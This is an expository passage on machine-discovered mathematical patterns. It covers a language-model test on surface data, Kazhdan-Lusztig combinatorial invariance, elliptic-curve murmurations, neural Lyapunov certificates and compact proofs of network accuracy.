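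The program also started only one subtraction away from b₁, since the list it received included both nullity(∂₁) and rank(∂₂). The researchers acknowledge that realising that the algebra of these matrices captures the shape of a surface was a historical breakthrough, and that their experiment may not fully control for this. The mathematician Michael Harris had earlier challenged AI developers to have a program rediscover the Euler characteristic from Euclid's axioms and its own constructions. Aggarwal and colleagues believe that one of their results essentially meets this challenge, although their program began with ranks and nullities. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Lakatos's, namely that feedback from proof can help a search pick out a useful combination of existing terms.

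Whether a statement can be proved also depends on the premises. From the data set of spheres, tori and collections of them, the program produced the conjecture that b₀ = b₂. This is true of every surface in the set, because each piece adds 1 to both numbers. But it does not follow from the rule about rank and nullity, which also holds for the Klein bottle, where b₀ is 1 and b₂ is 0. The prover found no proof, and the paper lists the statement among the system's failures. The program would have needed the premise that the surfaces have a consistent inside and outside to prove it.

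### The same data given to language models

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave five language models the data on spheres and tori, as rows of eight numbers without labels. They asked each model for a mathematically interesting formula that was true of a substantial part of the data. They used six versions of this request, with mild hints such as a suggestion to think about linear maps, and ran each ten times. A seventh version hinted strongly at "invariants of shape".

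| Model | Six requests with mild hints | Request with the strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 |

Betti numbers appeared many times in these models' training data, so the test measured whether the models could recognise a known concept, not whether they could invent one. Models trained after the first version of the paper appeared could mostly recount its details, which may have helped some of them.

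To succeed, an answer had to recognise that the rows describe the algebra of a triangulated surface and refer to the Euler characteristic or Betti numbers. Truth was not enough. Consider two rows from the data, the first for a torus and the second for a sphere:

939, 626, 313, 939, 312, 625, 627, 1

939, 626, 315, 939, 314, 625, 625, 1

The columns are E, F, V, E again, the ranks of ∂₁ and ∂₂, and their nullities. Astra's typical answer to the strong hint was that every row has the form

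3t, 2t, t + s + 1, 3t, t + s, 2t − 1, 2t − s, 1

where t is a whole number and s is 1 or −1. This is true of every row. It also contains both of the quantities the researchers were looking for, since V − E + F works out as s + 1 and b₁ as 1 − s. Astra did not say so, and the answer did not count as a success.

One of Fable's successful answers stated that E is one and a half times F, that rank and nullity add up correctly, that b₀ and b₂ equal the last column, and that b₁ is 0 or 2. Since the last column is always 1, some algebra shows that these conditions allow exactly the same rows as Astra's formula. The two models described the pattern equally accurately, and their scores differed because of the interpretation. In another answer, Astra noted that V − E + F takes only the values 0 and 2 and identified it as the form used for the Euler characteristic. The researchers marked this answer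 as an unsatisfactory partial success because it did not mention the underlying algebra.

The conjecturing program got credit whenever the right combination of ranks and nullities appeared in a statement, and it never had to interpret anything. It would have failed every time by the standard applied to the language models, so the results do not show that it is better than they are at finding the concept.

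Fable's answer still has a mathematical advantage. It identifies b₁ as twice the number of holes, so a reader can predict that a surface with two holes will have b₁ = 4 and V − E + F = −2. Astra's formula covers that surface if s can be −3, but the answer doesn't explain what s measures or why it should take that value.

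## How much of the pattern the theorems captured in algebra and number theory

Aggarwal and colleagues knew which concepts they were looking for before they ran their program. In two other cases, mathematicians began with an unnamed pattern found by a machine, defined it in several ways, and have spent years trying to prove theorems about it. The pattern from algebra led to hypercube decompositions, and the one from number theory is called murmurations. Both cases test the reply that a pattern becomes provable once somebody defines the right terms.

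### Polynomials for pairs of permutations

A permutation of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is an ordering of them, such as 2301. Its height is the number of pairs of entries in which the larger comes first. 2301 has height 4 because 2 and 3 both come before 0 and 1. The Bruhat graph has a vertex for each permutation and an edge between any two that differ by a swap of two entries, pointing from the higher permutation to the lower one. If downward paths lead from y to x, the interval [x, y] consists of all the vertices and edges on those paths.

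In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached a polynomial with whole-number coefficients to every such pair x, y. These polynomials appear throughout representation theory, the branch of algebra that uses matrices to study symmetry. The usual way to compute one starts at the permutation 0123 and works outwards, and it may need the polynomials of pairs outside [x, y]. In the 1980s Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval, meaning its graph without the permutations that label the vertices. This combinatorial invariance conjecture also covers the other Coxeter groups, a family of groups generated by reflections that includes the symmetries of the icosahedron.

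For example, the interval from 0213 up to 2301 has ten vertices: one at the bottom, four at each of the next two heights, and one at the top. The interval from 1032 up to 3120 contains different permutations but has the same shape, and both have the polynomial 1 + q. An older theorem shows that the polynomial is 1 only when every vertex of the interval has the same number of edges. Here the top and bottom have four each and the other eight vertices have three, so the polynomial cannot be 1.

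### From important edges to a definition

The team that worked on knot signatures also trained neural networks to predict Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials from the graphs of intervals. In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) report that attribution identified the edges that most influenced the networks' predictions as those that swap 0 with another entry. This suggested separating the permutations that have 0 in the same place as x from the rest of the interval.

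In the interval from 0213 to 2301, this set, called L, contains 0213, 0231, 0312 and 0321. The edges that enter L from outside form a regular pattern. Two of them, from 2013 and 1203, end at 0213 and form two sides of a square whose fourth corner is 2103. In larger intervals, three such edges can span a cube, and more can span a higher-dimensional hypercube.

Finding L requires the labels on the vertices, which the conjecture does not allow anyone to use. So Blundell and colleagues looked for properties of L that remain visible in the bare graph. They defined a hypercube decomposition as a part J of the interval that meets two conditions:

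- J consists of everything in the interval at or below some vertex other than y. Whenever J contains two touching edges of a diamond (one vertex at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom), it contains the whole diamond.
- At every vertex of J, the edges arriving from outside J fit into hypercubes. More exactly, any set of these edges whose starting points have no downward path between them spans exactly one hypercube.

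Their formula uses a rearranged version of the polynomial P. If the heights of x and y differ by d, it is

P*(q) = (P(q) − qᵈ P(1/q)) / (1 − q)

and anyone can recover P from it. When P is 1 + q and d is 3, P* is 1 + 2q + q². The formula expresses P* as the sum of an inductive piece, which comes from inside J, and a hypercube piece, which comes from the edges entering J at x. Both need only the polynomials of smaller intervals inside [x, y].

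In the example, with J = L, the two edges arriving at 0213 each contribute 1 to the hypercube piece, and the square they span contributes q − 1, for a total of 1 + q. The recipe then replaces q with 1/q and multiplies by q², which gives q + q². The four vertices of L form a diamond, whose inductive piece is 1 + q. The two pieces sum to 1 + 2q + q², the correct value.

Blundell and colleagues used geometric methods to prove that the formula is correct for L in every interval of permutations. They conjectured that it is correct for every hypercube decomposition. Since every interval of permutations has at least one such decomposition, proving the conjecture would prove combinatorial invariance for permutations and give a way to compute the polynomial from the bare graph.

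They checked the conjecture by computer for every decomposition of every interval in permutations of up to seven things, and for more than a million intervals in permutations of eight and nine. This rules out exceptions in permutations of up to seven things, but a rare one could still exist among larger permutations. The first conjecture about knot signatures had also held for millions of examples before it failed on a rare family.

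The definition of a hypercube decomposition does not work for every Coxeter group. Blundell and colleagues found an interval in the symmetry group of the icosahedron that has no such decomposition, so the formula cannot be applied to it.

### A proof of the conjecture that leaves the formula open

The new definition led to several partial results. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (Zannoni, 2026) describes a second formula of the same kind for the R-polynomials, a related family that carries the same information. Mathematicians have proved this formula for four "standard" decompositions, which exist in every interval of permutations, though some may coincide. But like L, the standard decompositions come from the labels.

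One way around this is to compare decompositions by applying two of them in succession and checking whether the order matters. For a suitable class of decompositions, researchers found by computer that the order never matters in permutations of up to six things. Zannoni proved that chains of such order-independent pairs connect all the standard decompositions of an interval. If such chains also connected the whole class, combinatorial invariance for permutations would follow.

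Other partial proofs of the conjecture did not depend on the general formula. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved it for a single coefficient in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. Another proof, which sorts the paths through an interval into groups called flipclasses, had covered all intervals of permutations whose top and bottom differ in height by at most 10.

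In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture by one of its models. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists it under combinatorics. Libedinsky (2026) writes in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* that the proof covers the conjecture in full generality. It therefore cannot rest on hypercube decompositions alone, because the interval in the icosahedron's group has none, though it could still use them for permutations. Libedinsky and other specialists mention the proof in the introductions to their papers but do not describe its method.

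The theorem does not imply the formula either. Combinatorial invariance means that all intervals of the same shape have the same polynomial. The formula also requires every hypercube decomposition to give that polynomial. Together, the new theorem and the one from 2022 prove the formula for any decomposition that matches L in some labelled interval of the same shape, but other decompositions may exist. In May 2026 Zannoni still called the general formula conjectural, and the specialists who discuss the OpenAI proof do not report that anyone has settled it. On the published evidence, the original target is proved, but the formula that came from studying the network is proved only in special cases.

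The theorem also does not provide a way to go directly from the graph to the polynomial, which was the network's task. It does allow a brute-force method. Given a bare graph known to come from permutations, a computer can search larger and larger sets of permutations for an interval of that shape, then use the labels to compute the polynomial. The theorem guarantees that any match will give the right answer. But this method does not show how the shape produces the polynomial, and Libedinsky lists a direct definition from the interval as "wide open".

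Libedinsky found such a definition in a neighbouring problem, which concerns certain Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of infinite Coxeter groups. The paper replaces the interval with a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. If two of these polytopes have exactly the same size and shape, their polynomials are equal, and one can construct the polynomial from the polytope alone. In one example, two different groups give the same five-dimensional polytope with 68 vertices. The standard formula sums over 1,920 elements for one group and 51,840 for the other, but produces the same polynomial. Libedinsky conjectured the result. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 tested it on many examples, then wrote a three-page proof from little more than the statement. Libedinsky corrected and expanded this proof and added the direct construction.

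Other specialists have continued to work with their own definitions since the OpenAI proof appeared. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the polynomials from shape alone for a family of intervals, including all those whose bottom permutation has height 0 or 1. Caselli and Marietti had wanted to prove combinatorial invariance, but believe their approach is still of interest. *Flip combinatorial invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) proves part of a stronger conjecture about flipclasses, which the OpenAI proof does not settle.

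### A wave in averages over elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists study it by counting solutions modulo a prime p, which are the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. The number a_p is p minus the number of these solutions. The equation above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5.

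A curve with only finitely many solutions in fractions has rank 0. The curve above has infinitely many, including (1/4, −5/8), and its rank is 1. Number theorists expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions modulo primes, and therefore lower values of a_p.

He and colleagues describe how simple machine learning methods led them to an exception. They represented each curve by its list of a_p values and trained a logistic regression model, which predicts rank from weighted sums of those values. The model distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96.1%. To see how the groups differed, they averaged a_p over similar curves, one prime at a time. The table shows some of these averages for curves with conductors between 200 and 400. The conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and its prime factors are the primes modulo which the curve develops a sharp point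 or crosses itself.

| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 79 | −0.742 | −0.542 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

At the prime 13, the curves of odd rank have more solutions on average, as expected, but at 53 they have fewer. With many more curves and primes, the averages form two waves that are roughly mirror images of each other. Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Murmurations in the depth aspect* that the discoverers named the pattern after the large-scale shapes that flocks of birds make in flight.

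The wave also appeared without any information about rank. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the data, to the curves' a_p values for the 564 primes below 4,096. Plotting the weights against the primes gave the same shape. The wave also keeps its shape as conductors grow. The peaks and crossing points for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000 line up once the horizontal axes are rescaled, although the three sets share no curves.

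Attribution methods also show the wave in more complicated networks, but the results are dominated by the Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already knew were related to rank. Yang-Hui He and colleagues say the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data, not training a complex model. At a 2023 workshop, experts remarked that people could have spotted the wave in data available in the 1950s.

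The wave is a pattern in averages over many curves, whereas the model makes predictions about one curve at a time. The rank-0 curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has a₅₃ = 12, so an average of −1.484 at that prime is a poor guide to any single curve. As with the knot signatures, a theorem about the wave would not show that the model's predictions are right.

### Making the wave precise

To prove something about the wave, mathematicians need a limit, such as a function that the averages approach as the conductors grow. They call this function the murmuration density, and they have changed the average several times to make the density easier to define and compute.

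Sawin and Sutherland (2025) review these changes in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*. One change was to replace the two waves with a single one. Every elliptic curve has a root number, which is 1 for rank 0 and −1 for rank 1. If a standard conjecture is true, the root number depends only on whether the rank is even or odd. Multiplying a_p by the root number flips the rank 1 wave, so both waves can go into the same average. The combined averages are smoother and converge faster, and existing methods handle root numbers well.

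Another change was to compare primes by the ratio p/N, where N is the curve's own conductor. Jonathan Bober suggested fixing a range of this ratio, adding a_p for each curve over the primes in that range, and then averaging over curves. This is known as local averaging.

Peter Sarnak proposed a general framework that relates the existence and form of the density to how many objects a family contains up to a given conductor. Burrin and colleagues explain that if the number of objects with conductor up to X grows like X², there are enough of them to average at a single prime, but if it grows only like X, one must also average over nearby primes.

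Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for the density of a larger family, the modular forms. These are highly symmetric functions that also have coefficients a_p and root numbers, and a whole number called the level corresponds to the conductor. Her theorem uses levels not divisible by any square larger than 1. For each level, the sum of the coefficients weighted by root numbers is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The Eichler–Selberg trace formula gives this trace without requiring the individual forms.

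Her theorem stays close to the original observation because it averages over forms of similar level at a single prime. Every elliptic curve also corresponds to a modular form of weight 2, the simplest type she covers. But the forms that come from elliptic curves are only a thin subset of the weight 2 forms, and the average over a whole family does not determine the average over a small part of it.

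Burrin and colleagues proved a formula for another family of modular forms, whose levels are odd powers of a fixed odd prime. They plotted the resulting density and found a robust oscillation, but they say its interpretation "remains elusive".

### Ordering elliptic curves by height

Sawin and Sutherland returned to elliptic curves but ordered them by height instead of conductor. Every elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B with whole numbers A and B, and its height is the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B². To list the curves up to a given height, one takes the pairs (A, B) in a rectangle and removes a few exceptions and repetitions. Mathematicians know a lot about averages over such lists but almost nothing about averages over curves ordered by conductor, for which Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects of even a partial result "grim".

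Changing the order had a cost. Sutherland had earlier found that the wave disappears when one averages a_p at a fixed prime over curves of similar height. Local averaging brings it back, and a formula called Voronoi summation shows why the ratio to the conductor is the right thing to use. Let ε be a curve's root number, and let W be a smooth function that picks out a range of ratios. In the form given by Kumar (2026), in *Murmurations in short intervals for elliptic curves ordered by height*, the simplest case is

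(ε/N) Σ aₙ W(n/N) = Σ (aₙ/√n) ∫ W(u) 2π√u J₁(4π√(nu)) du

Both sums run over all positive whole numbers n, and aₙ extends a_p to all of them. J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates like a slowly fading wave. The conductor N appears on the left but not on the right, so curves with very different conductors line up when compared by n/N.

The next step is to average the right-hand side over curves. The average of aₙ tends to 0 unless n is a perfect square. Writing n = m², and c(m) for the average of aₙ at that n, leaves the density

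2π√u Σ (c(m)/m) J₁(4πm√u)

where the sum is over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first term alone changes sign at about u = 0.09 and u = 0.31. For a conductor of 300, these ratios correspond to n of about 28 and 94. In the data of He and colleagues for conductors from 200 to 400, the even-rank average changes sign near 30 and 81. The agreement is rough, since those curves are in a different order and the averages are over primes only.

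Sawin and Sutherland proved this formula for sums over all n. They also proved a more complicated version that leaves out every n with a prime factor up to some limit P, and then lets P grow. This comes closer to a sum over primes, but composite numbers remain for every P. With P = 7, for example, the sum still includes 121 and 143 along with primes such as 11 and 13. For any fixed P, primes make up a shrinking share of the remaining numbers as the conductors grow. Sawin and Sutherland conjecture that a sum over primes alone has the same density, but consider this very difficult to prove.

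Tests of the conjecture on curves with heights up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) showed good agreement, but the measured averages were consistently slightly below the predicted values. No such bias appeared in tests of a version of the theorem that leaves out only multiples of a fixed set of small primes, so the bias seems to come from the primes themselves. It shrinks as the height grows, which suggests that it vanishes in the limit, but the theorem does not cover the sum in which it appears.

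Kumar showed that the range of n/N in the formula for all n can shrink almost as fast as X^(−3/10) as the maximum height X grows. Isolating a single n would require a much narrower range, about 1/N wide, because a typical curve's conductor N is roughly the same size as its height.

| What people average | Why they chose this version | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| a_p at each prime, over elliptic curves of the same rank and similar conductor | It revealed the wave in the data | Seen in data, no unconditional proof |
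| a_p times the root number at each prime, over modular forms of similar level | The trace formula gives the sum | Zubrilina proved an exact density |
| a_p times the root number over primes in a range of p/N, then over elliptic curves by height | The wave is visible, and the curves are easy to count | Sawin and Sutherland conjectured a density that fits the data |
| The same, but over whole numbers without small prime factors and with smooth weights | Voronoi summation applies | Sawin and Sutherland proved the density |

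The original form of the pattern, with elliptic curves ordered by conductor and averages taken at primes, is still unproved. Alex Cowan has derived a version for elliptic curves, but only by assuming several other conjectures. Number theorists changed the average because their methods of proof work for modular forms, for curves ordered by height and for sums that include composite numbers. They could have written down the original average decades ago, so a lack of vocabulary is not the obstacle.

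## Theorems stated about the network itself

Number theorists redefined the murmuration average until their methods could handle it. Another reply to the sceptic is to prove theorems about the trained network instead of describing the pattern. The network is a mathematical object, so people can prove that the function it computes has certain properties without having any concept of what that function captures.

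### Two neurons written out in full

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Here is a complete network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is 0. If x is negative, the first is 0 and the second is −x. So f(x) = |x|, which lies between 0 and 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1.

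Changing the weights gives a function with no familiar name:

g(x) = 0.7 ReLU(1.3x − 0.4) − 1.1 ReLU(0.6x + 0.5)

It is still easy to prove that g(x) lies between −0.76 and 0 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The second neuron switches on at x = −5/6 and the first at x = 4/13. The graph of g is straight except at these two points, so its highest and lowest values on the interval occur at a switching point or an endpoint. The four values are g(−1) = 0, g(−5/6) = 0, g(4/13) ≈ −0.753 and g(1) = −0.58.

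A statement that uses ReLU can be rewritten without it, since "y = ReLU(x)" means that either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0. The theorem about g therefore needs only addition, multiplication, comparison and a few decimals, all of which mathematicians can define in the foundational vocabulary. A network with millions of weights has a longer definition, but it can be written in the same vocabulary because a computer stores each weight with finitely many digits.

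Computers also round the result of each operation, so the function a device runs differs slightly from the exact formula. Both functions are precisely defined, but a theorem about one may not hold for the other. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in Lean, lets the user choose between a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic and a model that works with real numbers and rounds after each step.

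A network can also compute a different function from the one its makers wanted. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with two neurons and ten weights that learned to pick out the smaller of two numbers. It reads x₀, then x₁, and gives each position a score. ARC also built a version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After the hand-built version reads the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting each from the other gives scores of x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

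The trained network does almost the same thing as the handmade version, but for some inputs, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, and the network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. The theorem that the network always finds the smaller number is therefore true only of the handmade version.

### Learned certificates of stability

Few people would care about a bound on g. A learned function is more useful when an existing theorem implies that any function meeting certain conditions settles a question. Such a function is a certificate, which means that people can prove a theorem by checking its properties, even if no one understands how it was found.

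The best-developed case concerns systems that change over time according to an equation x′ = F(x), where x is a list of quantities and x′ is their rate of change. Suppose that F(0) = 0, so that a system at 0 stays there. This equilibrium is stable if the system will stay as close to 0 as anyone asks, provided it starts close enough. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that the equilibrium is stable if there is a smooth function V with two properties:

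- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- V never increases as the system evolves, which means that ∇V(x) · F(x) ≤ 0 for every x.

V is like the height of a landscape whose lowest point is the equilibrium. A system that never moves uphill cannot leave the bottom. For this argument to cover every starting point, V must also grow without limit in all directions.

For the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y, the function V = ax² + by² is a Lyapunov function for any positive a and b, because its rate of change, −2ax² − 2by², is negative everywhere except the origin. A stable system can thus have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and a stability proof can use any of them, whether or not it seems natural. People usually build them by hand from physical ideas such as energy, according to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025). There is no known general method for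 finding them.

A short system shows how awkward the search can be:

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed in 2011 that this system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. The function log(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function for it. Its rate of change is −2(x²(1 − y + y²) + y²)/(1 + x²), which is never positive because 1 − y + y² is always at least 3/4.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to produce a formula for V from a given system. They made most of the training examples by choosing V first and then constructing a system for which it works. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the transformer found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, while the best earlier method found one for 2.1%. On non-polynomial systems, for which no general algorithm existed,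 it succeeded on 12.7%. Nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable, so these figures do not show what share of the solvable problems it solved. The transformer also rediscovered a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for the system above.

Separate programs checked the answers. For polynomial systems, they tried to write the required quantities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For non-polynomial systems, the guarantee covers at least a ball around the equilibrium. Alfarano and colleagues call their procedure a black box, but its answers are ordinary formulas, so the sceptic could object that these certificates still use existing mathematical vocabulary.

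That objection does not apply when V is a neural network. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a ReLU network on sample points, then searches for points where the network violates Lyapunov's conditions. If it finds any, it adds them to the training data and repeats the cycle.

Like the proof about g, the search relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and V is linear within each one. Except at the equilibrium, V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the region's corners. The slope of V is also constant within a region, so only F varies in the second condition. One early candidate with eight neurons divided a square into 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The table shows networks that passed.

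| System | Neurons in each layer | Regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, with x and y from −10 to 10 | 8, 8 | 73 | 8.3 seconds |
| Lorenz equations, with settings that make them stable | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 seconds |
| Epidemic spreading among ten connected groups | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 seconds |
| Two-jointed robot arm controlled by another neural network | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 53 minutes |

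The function log(1 + x²) + y² also works for the first system. The network has about a hundred weights and no such compact formula, but it can be used in the same way in a proof.

These checks establish slightly less than a reader might expect from the word "stable". A system that starts near the edge of the square can leave it. From (10, 10), for example, x initially grows at a rate of 90. The conditions rule this out only for starting points in a region that lies entirely inside the square and where V is at most some constant. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) gives directly checkable conditions for such a region to be a valid certificate. Because of rounding, Yarbrough and colleagues also leave out a box extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction from the equilibrium. Convergence to the equilibrium from inside this box needs a separate argument,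 which is easy for the first system because xy is negligible there.

With those gaps closed, this is the best example for the reply. The theorem is about the epidemic or the robot arm, in terms that engineers already use, and V appears only in the proof, so nobody needs to know what V measures. The checker can be general-purpose software. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and Lean is among the programs that verify them.

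### Proofs of a network's accuracy

A theorem can also be about how well a network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. For each one, the researchers wanted to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b.

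Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is a record of running the program on one network's weights. The simplest such program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and gives the exact accuracy. It requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks operate. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each input gets. In these networks, the weight on a number rises by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, so the largest number usually outweighs the rest. The network then copies whichever number got the most weight. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies, four of which appear below.

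| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also keep only the dominant pattern in the attention weights | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. In general, shorter proofs left less unexplained. Knowledge of the network could also improve a bound without making the proof longer. The third strategy used the fact that some parts of the network barely respond to certain inputs. Without that fact, a proof of about the same length gave a bound of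 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

The bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, even among proofs of the same length. But the relationship is loose, and all 151 networks performed one simple task. The long proof in the first row shows that a tight bound alone doesn't indicate understanding, which is needed when the proof must also be short.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, needed a new concept to derive a useful accuracy bound for networks that had learned to combine two permutations of five things. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, but Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful bound from either explanation. They then noticed that the weights contain sets of vectors that the permutations only rearrange. In a network trained on permutations of four things, one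 such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. They named these sets "ρ-sets" and defined them in standard terms from group theory.

With this definition, they could build an idealised version of each network, check it with a single input, and bound how far the real network departs from it. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It proved nothing for roughly half, and many of these did not fit the ρ-set explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is.

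An old concept can also help. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that one of its layers approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of a rectangle under a curve. From this they proved that the relative error of the approximation is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the curve's frequency. The actual errors are 3% to 5%, and the researchers attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

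Gross and colleagues had a similar problem. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

This makes larger networks difficult. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. For a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, the method gives informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

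Proving a bound on a network's accuracy can be too hard even when the network has only 432 weights. ARC studied a network of this size that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out that several of its 16 neurons track the maximum of the numbers so far, in some cases leaving one out, but they could not explain most of the others. They have therefore relaxed the goal from proving a bound to estimating the accuracy from the weights, and would consider doing this as efficiently as testing random inputs a major breakthrough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this kind of efficiency for some networks with random weights, but describes trained networks as a key challenge.

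### From the network to knots and primes

A theorem about the knot-signature network is also a theorem about knots only if it relates the network's output to the signature. The bound on g could be proved from its weights alone, and so could a similar bound on the signature network's outputs, but a topologist would learn nothing from either. One candidate theorem is that the network's prediction is within 2 of the true signature for every hyperbolic knot. This held in the tests that Davies and colleagues ran, and it can be stated without any concept like natural slope.

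It is also false, which can be proved without using the weights. The network has only finitely many possible outputs, but the signatures of the highly twisted knots grow without limit, so some are much further than 2 from every possible output.

Proving a weaker claim for every knot would require facts about knots, such as Gordon and Litherland's theorem. Lyapunov's theorem connects an arbitrary function to the system's stability. Davies and colleagues had no comparable rule for deriving a theorem about signatures from a few checkable properties of their network.

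The claim that a network is always right can be true but very hard to prove. For example, a network might correctly report whether each whole number below 2⁶⁴ is prime. Given its weights, the claim that it does so can be stated in one line, but checking every number at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A shorter proof would have to connect the weights with divisibility, perhaps by showing that they carry out a known test for primes.

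For the transformers that find the largest number, a shorter description can save a lot of computation. If they had to handle ten numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about 170 billion times as much computation. By Gross and colleagues' formula, the second strategy in the table would take about six times as much.

A shorter proof may not always exist. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else in a given region is co-NP-complete. A single point is enough to refute the claim if it is false. But if every true claim of this type had a proof no longer than some fixed power of the network's size, then true claims in every other co-NP problem would have similarly short proofs, which most complexity theorists doubt. So there are probably networks with simple, true properties that nobody could prove in practice.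 This result concerns the worst case, and the networks in the stability table were easy enough to check.

### Theorems that nobody can read

When a network appears in the statement of a theorem, as it does in an accuracy bound, the full statement includes every weight. In Lean, a short name for the network can make the statement readable, but that name may stand for millions of numbers. Although a program can confirm that they are the right numbers, a reader learns only that this particular function has a certain accuracy, not what regularity it exploits.

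Researchers can try to prove that a more readable description matches the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds smaller circuits within image-recognition networks that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs. For language models, researchers often train a second network to imitate part of the model using features with human-readable labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove limits on how far the imitation can differ from the original when someone changes the wording of a sentence.

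For one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, retraining the imitation reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three could be proven to stay among the most active after changes of wording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. A limit on the numerical difference also doesn't show that the labels are right, for example that a feature labeled "pathogen" responds to pathogens.

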